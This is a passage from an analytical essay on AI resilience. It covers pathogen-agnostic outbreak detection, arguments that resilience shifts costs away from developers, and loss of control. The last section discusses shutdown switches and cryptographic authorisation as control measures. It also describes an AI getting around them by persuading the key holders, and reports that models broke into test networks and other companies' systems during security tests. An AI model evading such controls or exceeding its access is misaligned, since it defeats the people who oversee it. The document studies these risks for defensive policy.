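For biological threats, the Foundation prefers defences that do not depend on identifying the pathogen, because misused AI could help people create many different ones. Zaremba's examples include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of new outbreaks. This is a form of threat-agnostic planning, but only for biological threats. By contrast, DNA screening that compares orders with a list of dangerous sequences can miss anything that isn't on the list.

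SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* describes one example, a $17.2 million grant from the Foundation to speed up detection. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without first choosing which microbes to look for. It currently needs fourteen days to get from a sample to a result that people can act on, and aims to cut that to three within a year, mostly through faster transport, automated laboratory work and better data processing.

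Eleven days matter because early outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every $d$ days, acting eleven days sooner means acting when the outbreak is smaller by a factor of

$$2^{11/d}$$

That is about 13 for a doubling time of three days and about 3 for a doubling time of seven days. The calculation assumes that the sample contains the pathogen and that health authorities act on the result at once. If officials take two weeks to agree on a response, the outbreak keeps growing during that time.

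SecureBio says its system already detects pathogens without a predefined list, but that it still has to show the system can do so fast enough to protect people. It plans to have testers look for ways an attacker could evade detection. It also says a system that could protect a whole country would cost far more than this grant.

### Whether resilience shifts the burden to the public

Simons and colleagues object that the way companies and policy writers use the word "resilience" can make the spread of AI seem inevitable and pass responsibility to people downstream, who are then told to adjust. They point out that technology companies have used the term to publicize their charitable work and to argue against regulation. They also found that guidance on recommended use in Microsoft's documents moved responsibility for safe deployment to customers.

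The economics support the objection that resilience shifts costs from AI developers to others. Bengio and colleagues say that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each spend $1.5 million a year on faster recovery, and a fifth of the outages they prepare for come from attacks that AI made possible. About $300 million of the $1.5 billion they spend each year is then a cost of AI that no developer pays. Better safeguards at a few companies might have cost much less, and small hospitals and poor countries are the least able to afford their share.

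Public preparation could make developers less careful. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers use their framework when they assess a model's risks before release. A low preparedness score would be a reason to hold a model back, but a high score, achieved with taxpayers' money, could become a reason to release a riskier one. If the model is free to download, people will also use it in badly prepared countries, so the assessment should start with those countries.

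Even if the leading AI companies had perfect safeguards, attackers could turn to other models, so hospitals would still need offline backups. They also need these for accidents such as burst pipes. Bernardi and colleagues still hold developers responsible, asking them to test models before release, report the risks and invest heavily in better risk management. Only hospitals can practise working on paper, but legal liability or insurance could make developers bear part of the cost.

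Voluntary grants do this only in part, because the giver chooses the amount and the purpose. They can also create conflicts of interest. SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models and also takes the Foundation's money. It says the evaluation team has its own leadership and budget, and that the grant doesn't limit what anyone there may publish. Those are sensible protections, but an organisation that hopes for another grant may still feel some pressure.

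The objection is strongest when resilience replaces a safeguard. For example, a developer that drops a filter because hospitals now have better backups has shifted the burden to them. If the filter stays in place, hospitals that buy backups may still have a fair claim on the developer for part of the cost, but the developer has not shifted the burden.

### Loss of control

Resilience is hardest to apply to a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Gandhi and colleagues considered including this risk in their framework, but thought its definitions were too underdeveloped to use in assessing a society's capacity. Bernardi and colleagues included a gradual version, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them. They suggested that government agencies remove harmful AI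 decision-makers from critical roles, which assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that preparation can move some loss-of-control cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly". People don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system, he says, if they build on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled equipment. Power systems could keep a shutdown switch that nobody can disable over a network, and two people might have to be physically present to restart them. An AI system trying to stop people regaining control would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading the people who hold the keys.

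He also wants societies to be able to survive their own emergency measures. Shutting down data centres, networks or power grids could interrupt supplies of food and medicine for a great many people, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. Food reserves, medical stocks and spare power would make it easier to decide on a shutdown. He thinks a credible threat of shutdown might also deter an AI system from trying to take control.

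The opposing view is that nobody could manage such an event, so safety depends mainly on prevention. Gruetzemacher cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Baum, too, thought that lowering the probability might be more effective against an overwhelmingly powerful AI.

The disagreement comes down to one quantity. Let $p$ be the chance of a loss of control and $r$ the chance that people could not recover from it. The chance of a permanent loss is

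$$P = p\,r$$

With invented figures of 0.10 for $p$ and 0.9 for $r$, $P$ is 0.09. If Gruetzemacher's measures lowered $r$ to 0.6, $P$ would fall to 0.06. Halving $p$ instead would lower $P$ to 0.045, and doing both would lower it to 0.03. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put $r$ close to 1 regardless of preparation, so on their view only lowering $p$ would reduce $P$.

Nobody has measured $r$, and the available evidence on software barriers is discouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into even the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which casts doubt on the assumption in Gruetzemacher's examples that systems secure today would resist a superintelligent attacker. SecureBio notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had compromised other companies' real systems during security tests. These cases show that models already go beyond their intended limits, but they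 are little evidence of whether people could recover from a far more capable system. A physical switch is a better barrier than software, provided nobody persuades the operator not to use it.

Gruetzemacher concedes that his examples have limitations, that experts would need to draw up a complete list of such requirements, and that many measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide. He does not explain how anyone would detect and confirm a loss of control, and a shutdown switch is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. He argues more convincingly that governments could start this work now, without first solving the technical problem of giving AI the right goals or agreeing to slow its development. Food reserves would also help after a war or a volcanic eruption.

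Even complete success would leave an "extremely costly" event, which in his account could include a deliberate power shutdown that harms billions of people. Prevention avoids both that event and the permanent loss, so it should get most of the emphasis here, with physical shutdown and food reserves as a second line of defense. Developers and governments would also have to avoid treating the second line as permission to take more risk. In the example, if a lower $r$ encouraged developers to take risks that raised $p$ from 0.10 to 0.15, $P$ would return to 0.09, and a recoverable catastrophe would be much more likely than before.
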